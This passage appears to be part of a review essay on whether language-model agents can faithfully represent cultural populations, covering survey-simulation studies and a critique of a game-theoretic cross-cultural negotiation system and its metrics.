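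Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation between the person and a chatbot about careers or investments. The average homogenisation rate fell from 66 to 44 per cent, and GPT-5.1's fell from 81 to 32. But GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, to 0.54 with the career conversations and 0.57 with the investment ones, below the 0.58 it reached with no information about the person. Its answers had moved away from the group without moving closer to the individual, so a lower homogenisation rate means little if accuracy also falls. In a small trial, adding statements of values to the profile, as a chatbot's memory might, raised GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate to 93 per cent.

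### Societies too close together

These results concern people within groups, while *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested whether models can estimate how societies differ. It used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours, such as talking, kissing or reading a newspaper, would be in 10 situations. Four models estimated each society's average rating for all 150 combinations.

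| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation with the survey's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The middle column compares standard deviations across societies, so the models portrayed societies as differing less than half as much as they actually do. The correlations in the last column measure how accurately the models identified which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Correcting for noise raised these correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

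The low correlations are the more serious problem. A forecaster with weak information should predict small differences. In the standard statistical model, squared error is smallest when the spread of the forecasts equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation. With correlations near 0.3, the best forecasts would show only about 30 per cent of the real spread, but the models showed nearly 50 per cent. A designer who enlarged the models' differences to match the survey's would mostly enlarge their errors.

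The models did much better on behaviour that people consider vulgar, especially kissing and flirting, than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity. If so, models should do best on the differences that travellers and journalists remark on, and less well on habits nobody thinks worth recording, which may well include how siblings divide the care of a parent.

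Prompts in local languages helped somewhat. In a test with 16 societies, the models' answers varied less between societies than survey answers did, and local-language prompts closed 22 to 69 per cent of that gap, depending on the model. But the resulting differences matched the surveyed ones better in only two of the four models. None of the four reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where researchers had used the same Arabic questionnaire, so using the local language evidently doesn't substitute for local knowledge.

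When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. But actual Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in similarity to these default ratings. The models' defaults seem closer to how the models portray Americans than to how Americans actually respond. Developers might therefore correct an "English-speaking" agent less than a "Confucian" one, because the English-speaking agent's errors are harder for them to notice.

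### Too alike and too uniform at once

A model can make societies too similar to one another and also make the members of each society too alike. The first error shifts every group's average towards the model's own default, and the second narrows the spread of answers around each average. The table applies both errors to the invented groups A and B from the first section, whose members rated a parental support law from 1 to 5.

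| | True answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, number choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20, 10, 10, 20, 40 | 0, 0, 65, 35, 0 |
| Group B, number choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 35, 15, 10, 15, 25 | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 |
| Distance between the averages | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation in A and B | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Between-group share | 5% | 21% |
| Chance that a random member of B is keener than a random member of A | 27% | 0% |

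The simulation halves the distance between the groups. Yet the label predicts a person's answer far better than it does in reality, because the simulation removes almost all the disagreement within the groups. Two agents negotiating from the simulated answers would therefore appear close to a deal that few people would object to.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a score for whether simulated countries differ by the right amount. They begin with the share of respondents in country *c* who chose each answer to question *q*, written *p*<sub>c,q</sub>, and average these shares across countries to get *p̄*<sub>q</sub>. They then measure how far each country is from the average with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, *D*<sub>JS</sub>, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common:

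CD = average over all *c* and *q* of *D*<sub>JS</sub>(*p*<sub>c,q</sub>, *p̄*<sub>q</sub>)

The score is the simulated CD divided by the human CD, so 100 per cent means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. Chae and colleagues call anything higher caricature and anything lower flattening, although flattening here means smaller differences between countries, not less variety within one.

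The experiment tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions for six countries, and on a personality test for three. It simulated 300 respondents for each country in three ways. When the prompt said only that the respondent was born and lived in the country, scores ranged from 184 to 501 per cent. They ranged from 44 to 99 per cent with short personas expanded into profiles, and from 14 to 59 per cent with the most detailed personas, which specified personality, beliefs and lifestyle.

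The high scores appear to contradict Eriksson and colleagues, who found differences that were too small. The models and questions differ, but the difference in measures alone could produce this contradiction. In the table above, the simulated groups would score about 720 per cent, although their averages are only half as far apart as they should be. The score compares whole sets of answers, and two groups overlap little when the members of each agree with one another. When 300 respondents share a prompt, they probably give nearly identical answers, so a high score may reflect uniformity within each group more than extreme national positions.

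Chae and colleagues acknowledge a simple reason for the detailed personas' low scores. They drew the personal details from the same list for every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans had much the same mix of beliefs. More worryingly, these personas usually did best on conventional tests, which compare each simulated country with the real one separately and are poor at detecting lost differences between countries. When the researchers moved each country's real answers a fifth of the way towards the common average, the differences between countries fell to 62 per cent of their true size, but the error on the conventional tests was only 0.5 per cent of what models typically produce.

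Their own score also fails to detect swapped answers. A model that gave group A's answers to group B and group B's to group A would score 100 per cent. Designers need to check at least whether the averages are in the right order, how far apart they are, and how much people within each group differ.

Whether models agree with one another more than people do depends on the subject. Pothugunta and Lalor compared agreement among ten models with agreement among survey respondents in ten countries, including Japan. On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the answer that people leaned towards, but agreed on it more strongly than people did. On science and technology, the models agreed on answers that people often did not share. On happiness and well-being, they agreed less than people did, especially in countries with little ethnic diversity. The models came from several companies, so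 running agents on different models would not reliably reproduce the disagreement found among people.

Some members of a culture are also more likely than others to be left out. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and compared them with simulated populations. The simulations varied less than the people and tended to resemble adults aged 18 to 44 more than older ones. In a negotiation over parental support, this age bias would underrepresent the parents. In Singapore, the simulations fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

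Yao and colleagues also asked participants separately what they themselves valued and what they thought their community valued. In nearly all cases, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community valued. This resembles the earlier result on outsiders' imitations, except that here members of the culture held the stereotype themselves.

### Changes in wording and format

All these comparisons assume that a model answers the same question fairly consistently. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the words of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes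 often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, which is roughly how far a typical country is from the international average.

Answers to less direct questions were no more stable. The researchers had models choose between pairs of job applicants' cover letters, written to express opposite values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain itself before choosing changed its apparent preference for long-term over short-term thinking by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. In another test, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to choose. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. A negotiation also forces agents to take a position, so they may defend some positions only because the format requires one.

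Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from each country. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from those of human populations as the populations' answers were from one another. A prompt that software optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. By this measure, the average answers of Brazilians would still be a better guide to Japanese opinion than the answers of a model told to respond as a Japanese person.

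The lower ratio is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because it compares them with whole populations. In the two-country example from the previous section, the national averages were 10 points apart, but people were typically 20 points from their own country's average. A real citizen would therefore score about 2 on the same test. One model answer may do no worse than one citizen, though neither can represent a country.

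The higher ratio, 6.14, is harder to explain. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on a question, that ratio puts the models' answers about 0.7 of the scale away from those of the people they were supposed to represent. That is often close to giving the opposite answer, which is what would happen if a model mixed up which end of the scale means "agree".

Another experiment shows that models can misread the direction of an answer scale. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models answer 42 questions as respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. One model, Qwen 2.5-7B, ranked countries backwards on 11 questions. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, its ranking had a correlation of −0.82 with the real one. On ten of the 11 questions, a higher number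 meant less of what was asked about, and the prompt gave only the numbers. Naming the two ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem, so the model had ordered the countries roughly correctly by tolerance but applied the numbers in reverse.

Newer models have these difficulties too. Nguyen and Ahmad, whose twelve models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured how much each model's answers varied at random and with changes in wording, then compared this noise with the differences between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42 per cent. GPT-4o failed this test on six of ten questions, despite its reputation as a large and capable model. The test is strict, since even a fairly steady model will fail it on a question where all twelve give similar answers. Still, the results mean that small differences between models on the cultural map are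 not very reliable.

In studies of recent models, the models' errors are fairly stable even if individual answers are not. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study with a different question and a 0-to-100 scale, and all four models still made societies too similar each time. Wedgwood and colleagues measured the gap between a model's single answer and the range of answers people gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-5.4 to answer as someone from a country reduced this gap only from 0.34 to 0.31. Asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it to 0.27. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, each instruction reduced the gap by about 0.02. The gap could never reach zero, because no single answer can match a divided population, but naming a country helped only slightly. The studies measure different things, so they can't show whether GPT-5.4 is steadier than the models Khan and colleagues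 tested.

### Whether longer descriptions help

Labels give poor results, but adding facts about the people behind them did not improve Qwen's results in Wang's European study. The study gave models profiles of real respondents, built from up to 20 facts, and measured how closely the ranking of countries by simulated average matched the real ranking. With only age, gender and birth year, Qwen's median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone gave an equally high correlation. With the full profile, it was only 0.44. Adding political views, or education, work and income, made the ranking slightly less accurate.

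Wang gave every respondent the wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On questions with an ordinary scale, the match with the respondents' real country fell to 0.34, compared with 0.40 when the prompt named no country. This showed that the model was using the country's name.

None of this helped the model much in predicting individuals' answers. Within a country, the correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.03 in the median case. An ordinary regression using five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the facts were informative, but the models failed to use them. The simulated answers also had only about 60 per cent of the real spread, and in a repeated run, 95 per cent of the variation between simulated respondents from the same country was random.

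Wang estimated national averages more accurately without a language model, simply by using survey results from each country's neighbours. The typical error was 0.056 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.180 for Qwen. Both models in the study are small, and Europe is better documented than most regions, so the gap may differ for other models and regions. Copying from neighbours would also fail badly for Japan on care for parents, because its answers are far from China's and South Korea's. But a developer who has survey data from nearby countries should at least check that an expensive agent beats a simple average.

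The cultural label also dominates when models judge pictures. *Jury Duty* (2026) had six models rate images from China and the United States while speaking as Chinese or American people. The label moved the ratings in the expected direction, but a more detailed persona hardly changed them. Models speaking as Americans still rated images of Chinese food and drink more than a point higher than the least enthusiastic Americans did.

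Models match a culture's survey answers better when they are given descriptions of people's values than when they are given lists of personal facts. Abels and colleagues took World Values Survey respondents' answers to the cultural map's questions and rewrote each answer as a sentence about what that person believed. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then answered other survey questions as each person, and the researchers averaged the results for ten places, among them Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. In most cases, these averages were closer to the real ones than the averages models produced from country names or demographic profiles. The largest gains were for places that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. The sentences also worked better than giving the models the same survey answers as examples.

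Once a persona described someone's values, adding their nationality made only a modest difference. A good value description may make the cultural label largely unnecessary. But the descriptions came from real people in the right proportions, so a designer would need a survey to write them. The spread of answers also improved, but it stayed well below the human level until the researchers applied the statistical correction described in the first section. Abels and colleagues warn that these gains apply to populations and don't imply accurate predictions about individuals.

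The wording of the instruction matters as well as its content. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers and tested nine common kinds of prompt on five open models, using groups within the United States. Presenting the identity as an exchange between an interviewer and an interviewee made the models' self-descriptions less stereotyped and brought their survey answers closer to those of the group. So did using a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of "a Hispanic woman". Size did not help, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

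Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson had also found that using names made models' answers for Black men and women closer to those given by members of those groups, with some exceptions. Names probably help because people sign what they write, so their words appear near their names more often than near group labels. But prompting with names still relies on a model's associations. Lutz and colleagues prompted models only in English, but models playing Hispanic people replied in another language up to 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other groups. A cultural negotiator can't easily use names either, because a name identifies one person and the negotiator has to speak for millions.

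The table separates what these additions do for a group's average from what they do for the differences among its members.

| Addition to the prompt | Averages | Spread among members |
|---|---|---|
| Country name | Large gain in ranking countries in Wang's study, but poor estimates of their actual levels | Too narrow |
| Demographic facts | No consistent gain beyond the country name | Too narrow, with answers drawn towards the group's typical ones |
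| Detailed personas unrelated to the country | Often a closer match for each country, but differences between countries mostly lost | Not measured separately |
| Sentences based on respondents' own values | Clear gain, largest for underrepresented countries | Wider but still too narrow without a statistical correction |
| Names and interview format | Closer match with the group's opinions | Less stereotyped self-descriptions, but no proof of realistic spread |

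For a negotiator, a better average mainly improves the opening position, while spread matters more when the agent has to decide what to concede.

### From survey answers to arguments

If a designer solved these problems and an agent's survey answers matched its population's exactly, the agent could report truthfully how many people accept a duty to care for their parents, and an observer could catch it if it falsely claimed that most Japanese people do. But the agent would also have to choose arguments, rank its demands and judge trades, and answers to general questions are a weak guide to all three.

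Yao and colleagues tested this with people rather than models. Participants completed a 21-question survey of Schwartz's ten basic values, then chose realistic situations from their own culture and ranked the values that mattered in each. A person's survey answers predicted which of two values they would put first only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 21 questions measure ten values only roughly and a language model had to match participants' own terms to Schwartz's list. Even so, knowing that a woman generally values tradition barely helps predict whether she would put it first when her brother refuses to pay.

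Priorities also changed with the subject. Across the four cultures, participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on questions of law and social justice (0.20 compared with 0.15), but much more weight to self-direction on personal life choices (0.36 compared with 0.12). A parental maintenance law involves both subjects. An agent representing the same people accurately might therefore stress obligations if it treats the law as a legal question, or freedom if it treats it as a decision about how to live.

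Yao and colleagues also give a real example of people giving the same answer for different reasons, a problem noted earlier. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public safety and order. A survey would show them agreeing, but they would disagree about a law that punished true reports likely to cause a panic.

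Who loses from a trade depends on which opinions people hold together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that models steered towards demographic groups did not reproduce how people's answers to different questions are related, and that checking each question separately can miss this. Suppose 60 people in 100 support the maintenance law and 60 support a higher state pension. Between 20 and 60 people could support both. If 20 do, another 40 want only the law, and they get nothing they asked for when the agent trades it for the pension. If 60 do, everyone who supports the law also wants the pension, so they still get one of the two things they wanted. A simulation could get both totals right but the overlap wrong, and an agent relying on it could misjudge who would be hurt.

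The models are also weakest on trust in institutions, which this trade depends on. Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming a country improved answers most on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. Whether people would give up a legal claim on their children for a promised pension depends partly on whether they trust the state to keep paying it. An agent that is right about its people's respect for their parents but overestimates their trust in government could make a bad bargain for them.

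In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), researchers gave agents personas combining age, gender, class, nationality, political ideology and personality, and had pairs of them debate moral dilemmas. Ideology and personality predicted the agents' moral judgments best, and liberal, open-minded personas were more persuasive. A developer who made one cultural agent a little more open-minded than the other could therefore give it an advantage that comparing the agents' answers with survey answers would not reveal.

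## Simulated negotiations between cultural agents

Bargaining between two cultural agents can introduce errors that would not show up in either agent's survey answers. It can reward an agent for repeating its opening line, draw one agent towards the other, or end before the two sides agree. Zhang and colleagues at Peking University built the clearest example, the system behind the elderly-parents case.

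### How the Peking University system works

The system has one agent for each of the cultural map's eight clusters, and each agent is based on a single country. Besides China and the United States, the countries are Iraq (African-Islamic), Russia (Orthodox Europe), Mexico (Latin America), Denmark (Protestant Europe), Spain (Catholic Europe) and Thailand (West and South Asia).

For each country, a language model turned multiple-choice answers from the World Values Survey into open questions with replies of two or three paragraphs. The replies kept the survey's proportions, so if 30 per cent of respondents chose an option, about 30 per cent of the replies to that question defended it. The eight sets totalled about 150,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B for each country, training the finished model further so that it would answer more like the examples.

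In the negotiation, each agent also receives a value description like the one quoted in the first section. Its instructions, in order of importance, are to keep to its core values, consider what the other side could accept, and avoid repeating itself.

An agent's position consists of guidelines, short principles such as "Respect Family Decisions", each with a reason and an explanation. Every guideline has a weight that shows how much the agent emphasises it, and an agent's weights add up to 1. In each round, software first finds weights that form a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could raise its score by changing only its own weights. Each agent then looks for weaknesses in the other's position, drafts several new guidelines and adds the one with the highest score. The talks end when neither agent can find a new guideline that raises its score. This approach, called Policy-Space Response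 Oracles, suits games with too many possible strategies to list, because the software works with only a few at a time.

Zhang and colleagues print one negotiation in full, about whether parents in societies that value group harmony should have full control over their children's upbringing, including their careers and relationships.

| Agent | Guideline | Weight at the start | Weight after two rounds |
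|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | Respect Personal Autonomy | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| English-speaking | Prioritize Individual Rights Always | – | 0.17 |
| English-speaking | Respect Diverse Family Models | – | 0.17 |
| African-Islamic | Respect Family Decisions | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| African-Islamic | Balance Autonomy with Empathy | – | 0.17 |
| African-Islamic | Consider Cultural Values Individual Freedoms | – | 0.60 |

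The English-speaking agent still put 84 per cent of its weight on autonomy and rights. The African-Islamic agent kept less than a quarter of its weight on its opening principle and moved most of it to a guideline that balances personal freedom with cultural norms, so it made most of the concessions. Which agent concedes more can change with the topic. In another printed example, about whether leaders should publicly criticise a foreign country's immigration policy, the English-speaking agent moved to the position that they should not, and both agents put just over 60 per cent of their weight on respecting sovereignty.

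### How agents score a proposal

An agent chooses between possible guidelines with a utility function, a formula that gives each one a score. The formula has three parts, weighted 5:5:2:

utility = (5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty) / 12

Software converts each guideline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar two lists are, where a score of 1 means a perfect match.

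- Consistency is the new guideline's similarity to the agent's own first guideline.
- Acceptance is its average similarity to the other agent's current guidelines, counting those with more weight more heavily.
- Novelty is 1 minus its similarity to the closest guideline the agent has already proposed.

Suppose the "Confucian" agent in the elderly-parents case begins with "The law should make adult children support their parents", and the "English-speaking" agent replies that support should be voluntary. The Confucian agent then considers two proposals. The similarities in this example are invented.

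| Proposal | Consistency | Acceptance | Novelty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law should make adult children support destitute parents | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| The state should pay every old person an adequate pension | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The agent proposes the narrower law because it resembles the agent's first statement more than the pension does, although the pension is closer to the other side's position and might do more for the parents. The pension's higher novelty score makes up for only part of its lower consistency score. In the first round, the only earlier guideline is the opening one, so novelty equals 1 minus consistency. Before the division by 12, moving 0.1 further from the opening statement subtracts 0.5 points for consistency and adds 0.2 for novelty.

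The consistency formula protects an early stereotype. The previous sections gave good reasons to doubt that people under the Confucian label want a maintenance law more than a pension. If the agent opens by proposing the law because its value description mentions filial duty, the formula penalises it for correcting the mistake. The formula measures how closely the agent keeps to its first position, and nobody in China is asked whether that position was right.

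Similarity is also a poor test of what the other side would accept. Programs that compare sentences this way often rate a statement and its negation as very similar, because the two share a subject and most of their words. "Children should be legally obliged to support their parents" could be rated as close to "children should not be legally obliged to support their parents." An agent can also raise its score by borrowing its opponent's words. In the printed negotiation, "Balance Autonomy with Empathy" takes its main term from the opponent's opening guideline, which may account for part of its score.

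None of the three parts measures what an agreement would do. They leave out care, money and lost wages, as well as the result of failed talks, which the Nash bargaining solution takes into account. The daughter who gives up £300 a week to look after her mother could affect the score only if an agent wrote a guideline about her.

### Equilibrium without agreement

Zhang and colleagues define consensus as a Nash equilibrium and say the underlying idea comes from Rawls's overlapping consensus. But two agents can be in equilibrium without agreeing on anything.

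In a simplified case that leaves out novelty, each agent's score is the sum of consistency and acceptance. Two agents' opening guidelines have a similarity of 0.4, and each has a similarity of 0.65 to a possible compromise. If both agents keep their opening guidelines, each scores 1 for consistency and 0.4 for acceptance, or 1.4 in total. If only one switches to the compromise, it scores 0.65 for each, or 1.3, so neither gains by switching alone. The agents therefore remain in an equilibrium where they disagree, although if both switched, each would score 0.65 for consistency and 1 for acceptance, or 1.65.

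Adding new guidelines each round gives the agents more chances to escape, but the talks stop when the scores stop rising, even if the agents still disagree. When Zhang and colleagues gave consistency more weight and acceptance less, the agents needed fewer rounds, which the researchers describe as more efficient consensus. But agents that give less weight to the other side's view will also run out of worthwhile concessions sooner, which may explain this odd result.

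### What the 84 per cent measures

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues collected 457 contentious questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. They ran seven of the 28 possible pairs of agents and compared the negotiation with the plain debate described in the first section and with "consultancy", in which each agent answers alone, then revises its answer with the other culture in mind. Zhang and colleagues report these acceptance rates:

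| Pair | Negotiation | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Iraq | 90.87% | 55.05% | 53.77% |
| United States and Iraq | 83.31% | 20.30% | 28.29% |
| Russia and Mexico | 84.49% | 49.35% | 48.11% |
| United States and China | 77.24% | 18.87% | 22.52% |
| Denmark and Iraq | 87.02% | 47.66% | 53.48% |
| Spain and Thailand | 85.60% | 45.75% | 45.64% |
| United States and Thailand | 78.62% | 35.11% | 35.24% |
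| Average | 83.88% | 38.87% | 41.00% |

The gap between the methods is large, but "acceptance" has an unusual definition here, which also differs from the one in the utility function. It depends on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. The software calculates each agent's perplexity on the other's statement and takes the difference between the two. A topic counts as accepted if that difference is smaller at the end of the talks than at the start. The 83.88 per cent is the share of topics that meet this condition.

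A topic can pass even when the agents have moved further apart. Suppose the Confucian agent's perplexity on the English-speaking agent's opening statement is 20, and the English-speaking agent's perplexity on the Confucian agent's opening statement is 30, a difference of 10. If both perplexities rise to 60 by the end, the difference falls to 0 and the topic passes, although each agent now finds the other's statement much harder to predict. A topic also passes however little the difference falls. If talks changed the difference only at random, about half of the topics would pass, so consultancy and debate did worse than chance on average.

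An agent's opening position also sometimes differed between methods. On whether to criticise immigration policy, the English-speaking agent opened the debate with a strong defence of leaders who speak out for their citizens, but its opening statement in the negotiation already stressed respect for other countries' sovereignty. Some of the negotiation's apparent success may come from this milder opening.

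Zhang and colleagues also checked whether agents kept their values. A statement could support, oppose or be neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values, and they counted how many of these stances were the same at the end as at the start. On average, agents kept 56 per cent of their stances in negotiation and 50 per cent under each of the other methods. For Spain and Thailand, agents kept more in debate (57 per cent) than in negotiation (54 per cent). Even agents strictly instructed not to violate their values changed more than four stances in ten on average.

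The evidence that debate drifts towards the American side is a plot of agreements between the American and Thai agents. Negotiated agreements fall close to the line midway between the two opening positions, while debated ones cluster nearer the American side. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's original Western lean remains after fine-tuning and re-emerges when the agents argue. The plot supports using their negotiation method to limit this drift, at least for this pair.

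But a midpoint is fair only if the opening positions are accurate. In the invented survey from the first section, average support for the law was 3.5 out of 5 in group A and 2.8 in group B, so the midpoint is 3.15. If group A's agent is a caricature with an average of 4.4, even unintentionally, the agreement moves to 3.6, which is stricter than group A's own average.

*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds large-scale human studies and reports that negotiation produced better and more balanced agreements than the alternatives, with less drift towards Western values. Human judgments are much better evidence than perplexity that an agreement is reasonable. But they don't show whether the people each cultural label describes would consent, since someone can judge a clause balanced without having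 to live under it.

The 2026 version also reports that training models on the negotiations reduced the distance between cultures by up to 95.53 per cent. This is a warning for representation, because the populations' own values haven't changed. If two agents for different populations end up with nearly the same values, at least one has stopped representing its population. A developer who wants a single model that offends nobody might still welcome the result. In the 2025 version, both agents in a pair moved towards the traditional end of the cultural map, so the more traditional one moved away from its counterpart's starting point.

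### Whom the eight agents represent

Using one country per cluster narrows some labels even more than it narrows "Confucian" and "English-speaking". Iraq represents a cluster that includes Nigeria and Pakistan, and Thailand represents one that includes India. The fine-tuning preserved some disagreement within each country, because the examples included minority answers in proportion, but the negotiation discards it. An agent fine-tuned on arguments from both supporters and opponents of a maintenance law still opens with one position and tries to stay close to it.

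The choice of topics also favours stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if at least two major cultural spheres took opposing sides on it and it involved values those spheres would not negotiate away. People and language models made these judgments, and the screening instructions did not require them to check survey answers. Those answers don't always show the expected divide. For example, the survey section showed that South Koreans are much closer to Britons than to people in mainland China on care for elderly parents.

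Zhang and colleagues checked the agents by placing them on the cultural map and calculating their Hofstede scores, and concluded that the agents captured each culture's distinctive features. The map is a weak test because its ten questions come from the survey that supplied the training examples. Hofstede's questionnaire is a more independent test. The table compares the agents' individualism scores with the scores that Hofstede and his colleagues have long published for people in the same countries. The published score for Iraq is an estimate.

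| Country | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 110 | 39 |
| Iraq | 96.95 | 30 |
| Thailand | 72 | 20 |
| China | 63.75 | 20 |
| Spain | 56.5 | 51 |
| United States | 50 | 91 |
| Mexico | 49.15 | 30 |
| Denmark | −13.3 | 74 |

The order is closer to reversed than correct, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Denmark has the second most individualist people in the table but by far the least individualist agent. The Chinese agent is more individualist than the American one, which reverses the contrast that the elderly-parents case depends on.

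Hofstede's manual lets researchers add a constant to every country's score on a dimension to bring the scores into a convenient range. That can't help here, because adding 20 to each agent's score would make Denmark's positive but still leave it last, 123 points behind Russia.

Other scores suggest that some agents barely distinguished between the questions. On masculinity, the American, Mexican and Thai agents all scored 43, the constant that Zhang and colleagues added. Their answers must have cancelled out, as they would if an agent called every feature of a job equally important. The agents did better on power distance, where China's scored highest and Denmark's lowest, as one might expect. But Russia's agent scored 0, whereas Hofstede's figure for Russians is 93.

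These scores don't prove that the Chinese agent would argue like an individualist, because the value description it uses during the talks isn't individualist. But if the agent takes its position from that description, 150,000 examples of survey answers may add little to what a designer wrote on one page.

### Value diversity

Testing agents one at a time can also miss a fault in the group. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured value diversity, which is how far the answers of agents assigned to different cultures differ from one another. For two agents, the score is

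√Σ(*x*<sub>q</sub> − *y*<sub>q</sub>)² / √ΣΔ<sub>q</sub>²

where *x*<sub>q</sub> and *y*<sub>q</sub> are their answers to question *q*, and Δ<sub>q</sub> is the largest difference the question allows. Xu and colleagues averaged this over all pairs of agents and multiplied it by 100, so 0 means identical answers and 100 means opposite extremes on every question.

The study used 223 World Values Survey questions, 19 countries and 18 models. In the main test, one model played five people, one each from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most diverse group, run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a diversity score of 36.12, and the least diverse scored 20.44. The same calculation on human survey results gave 44.07. Newer models did not reliably score higher. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, while the smaller, older GPT-5 mini scored 31.43.

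Even these scores include some random variation. When Xu and colleagues told all five agents to answer as Chinese people, the agents still differed by 4.57 to 15.21 points, depending on the model. Using a different model for each country helped only slightly. The best of nearly 1.9 million combinations beat the most diverse single-model group by 1.65 points. Choosing other countries didn't close the gap either, and the gap grew as the groups got larger.

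Diversity had almost no relationship with alignment, which is how closely each agent matched its own country. The correlation was −0.12, though with only 18 groups the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.56 to 0.37. A test of alignment can give the same score to agents that erase the difference between two countries and agents that exaggerate it. Suppose the most common answers in two countries are 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. If both agents answer 3, each is wrong by one point and they don't differ at all. If they answer 1 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but they differ by twice as much as the countries do.

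More diversity is not always an improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents were the most diverse but matched their countries relatively poorly, so some of their differences were mistakes. Grok 3's agents matched their countries well and differed much less from one another.

The human figure of 44.07 should also be interpreted with care, because Xu and colleagues represented each country by its most common answer to each question. In the invented survey, the most common answer is 5 in group A and 1 in group B, so this method gives the maximum difference score of 100. The groups' averages differ by only 0.7 points on a scale with a range of 4, which would score 17.5. The method can also hide differences, because two countries can share a most common answer even when the proportions of people who gave other answers differ greatly.

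Cultural agents should not aim for 44.07, because they could reach it by treating each country's largest bloc as the whole country, which is stereotyping. The conclusion that models make cultures too similar is better supported than the size of the gap, because Eriksson and colleagues also reached it using national averages.

### Agents that talk themselves into agreement

Xu and colleagues then let the agents see one another's answers before answering again. They thought contact with outsiders might make each agent defend its own culture more firmly, as a theory from social psychology predicts for people. Instead, diversity fell in every group they tested, by 1.27 points on average after one round. Over five rounds, some groups held steady and others kept losing diversity, but none returned to its starting level. The average loss is small compared with the initial gap, but it is notable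 because the agents had no reason to compromise. They were told only that they might consider the other answers.

After the talks, each agent matched its country about as well as before, and most matched slightly better. A developer who checked the agents one by one would find nothing wrong.

A budgeting exercise suggests how similarity among agents might affect a decision. Groups of five agents voted on 13 public projects, from security cameras to green energy. Each agent had four votes and the exercise was repeated 20 times, so each group cast 400 votes. The least diverse group concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the most diverse group spread them much more widely. But the two groups represented different countries, so the result can't show that diversity caused the spread. None of the 13 projects was care for elderly people, so even a diverse group couldn't have voted for it.

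When models come to agree, the values they cite can change along with their conclusions. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models debate who was to blame in everyday dilemmas. When two models reached the same verdict, the values they invoked became more alike, and a model that changed its verdict sometimes adopted values that only its opponent had mentioned at first. This may be reasonable for a model that speaks for itself, but a cultural agent that did the same would be changing the values it represents because of an argument its principal never heard.

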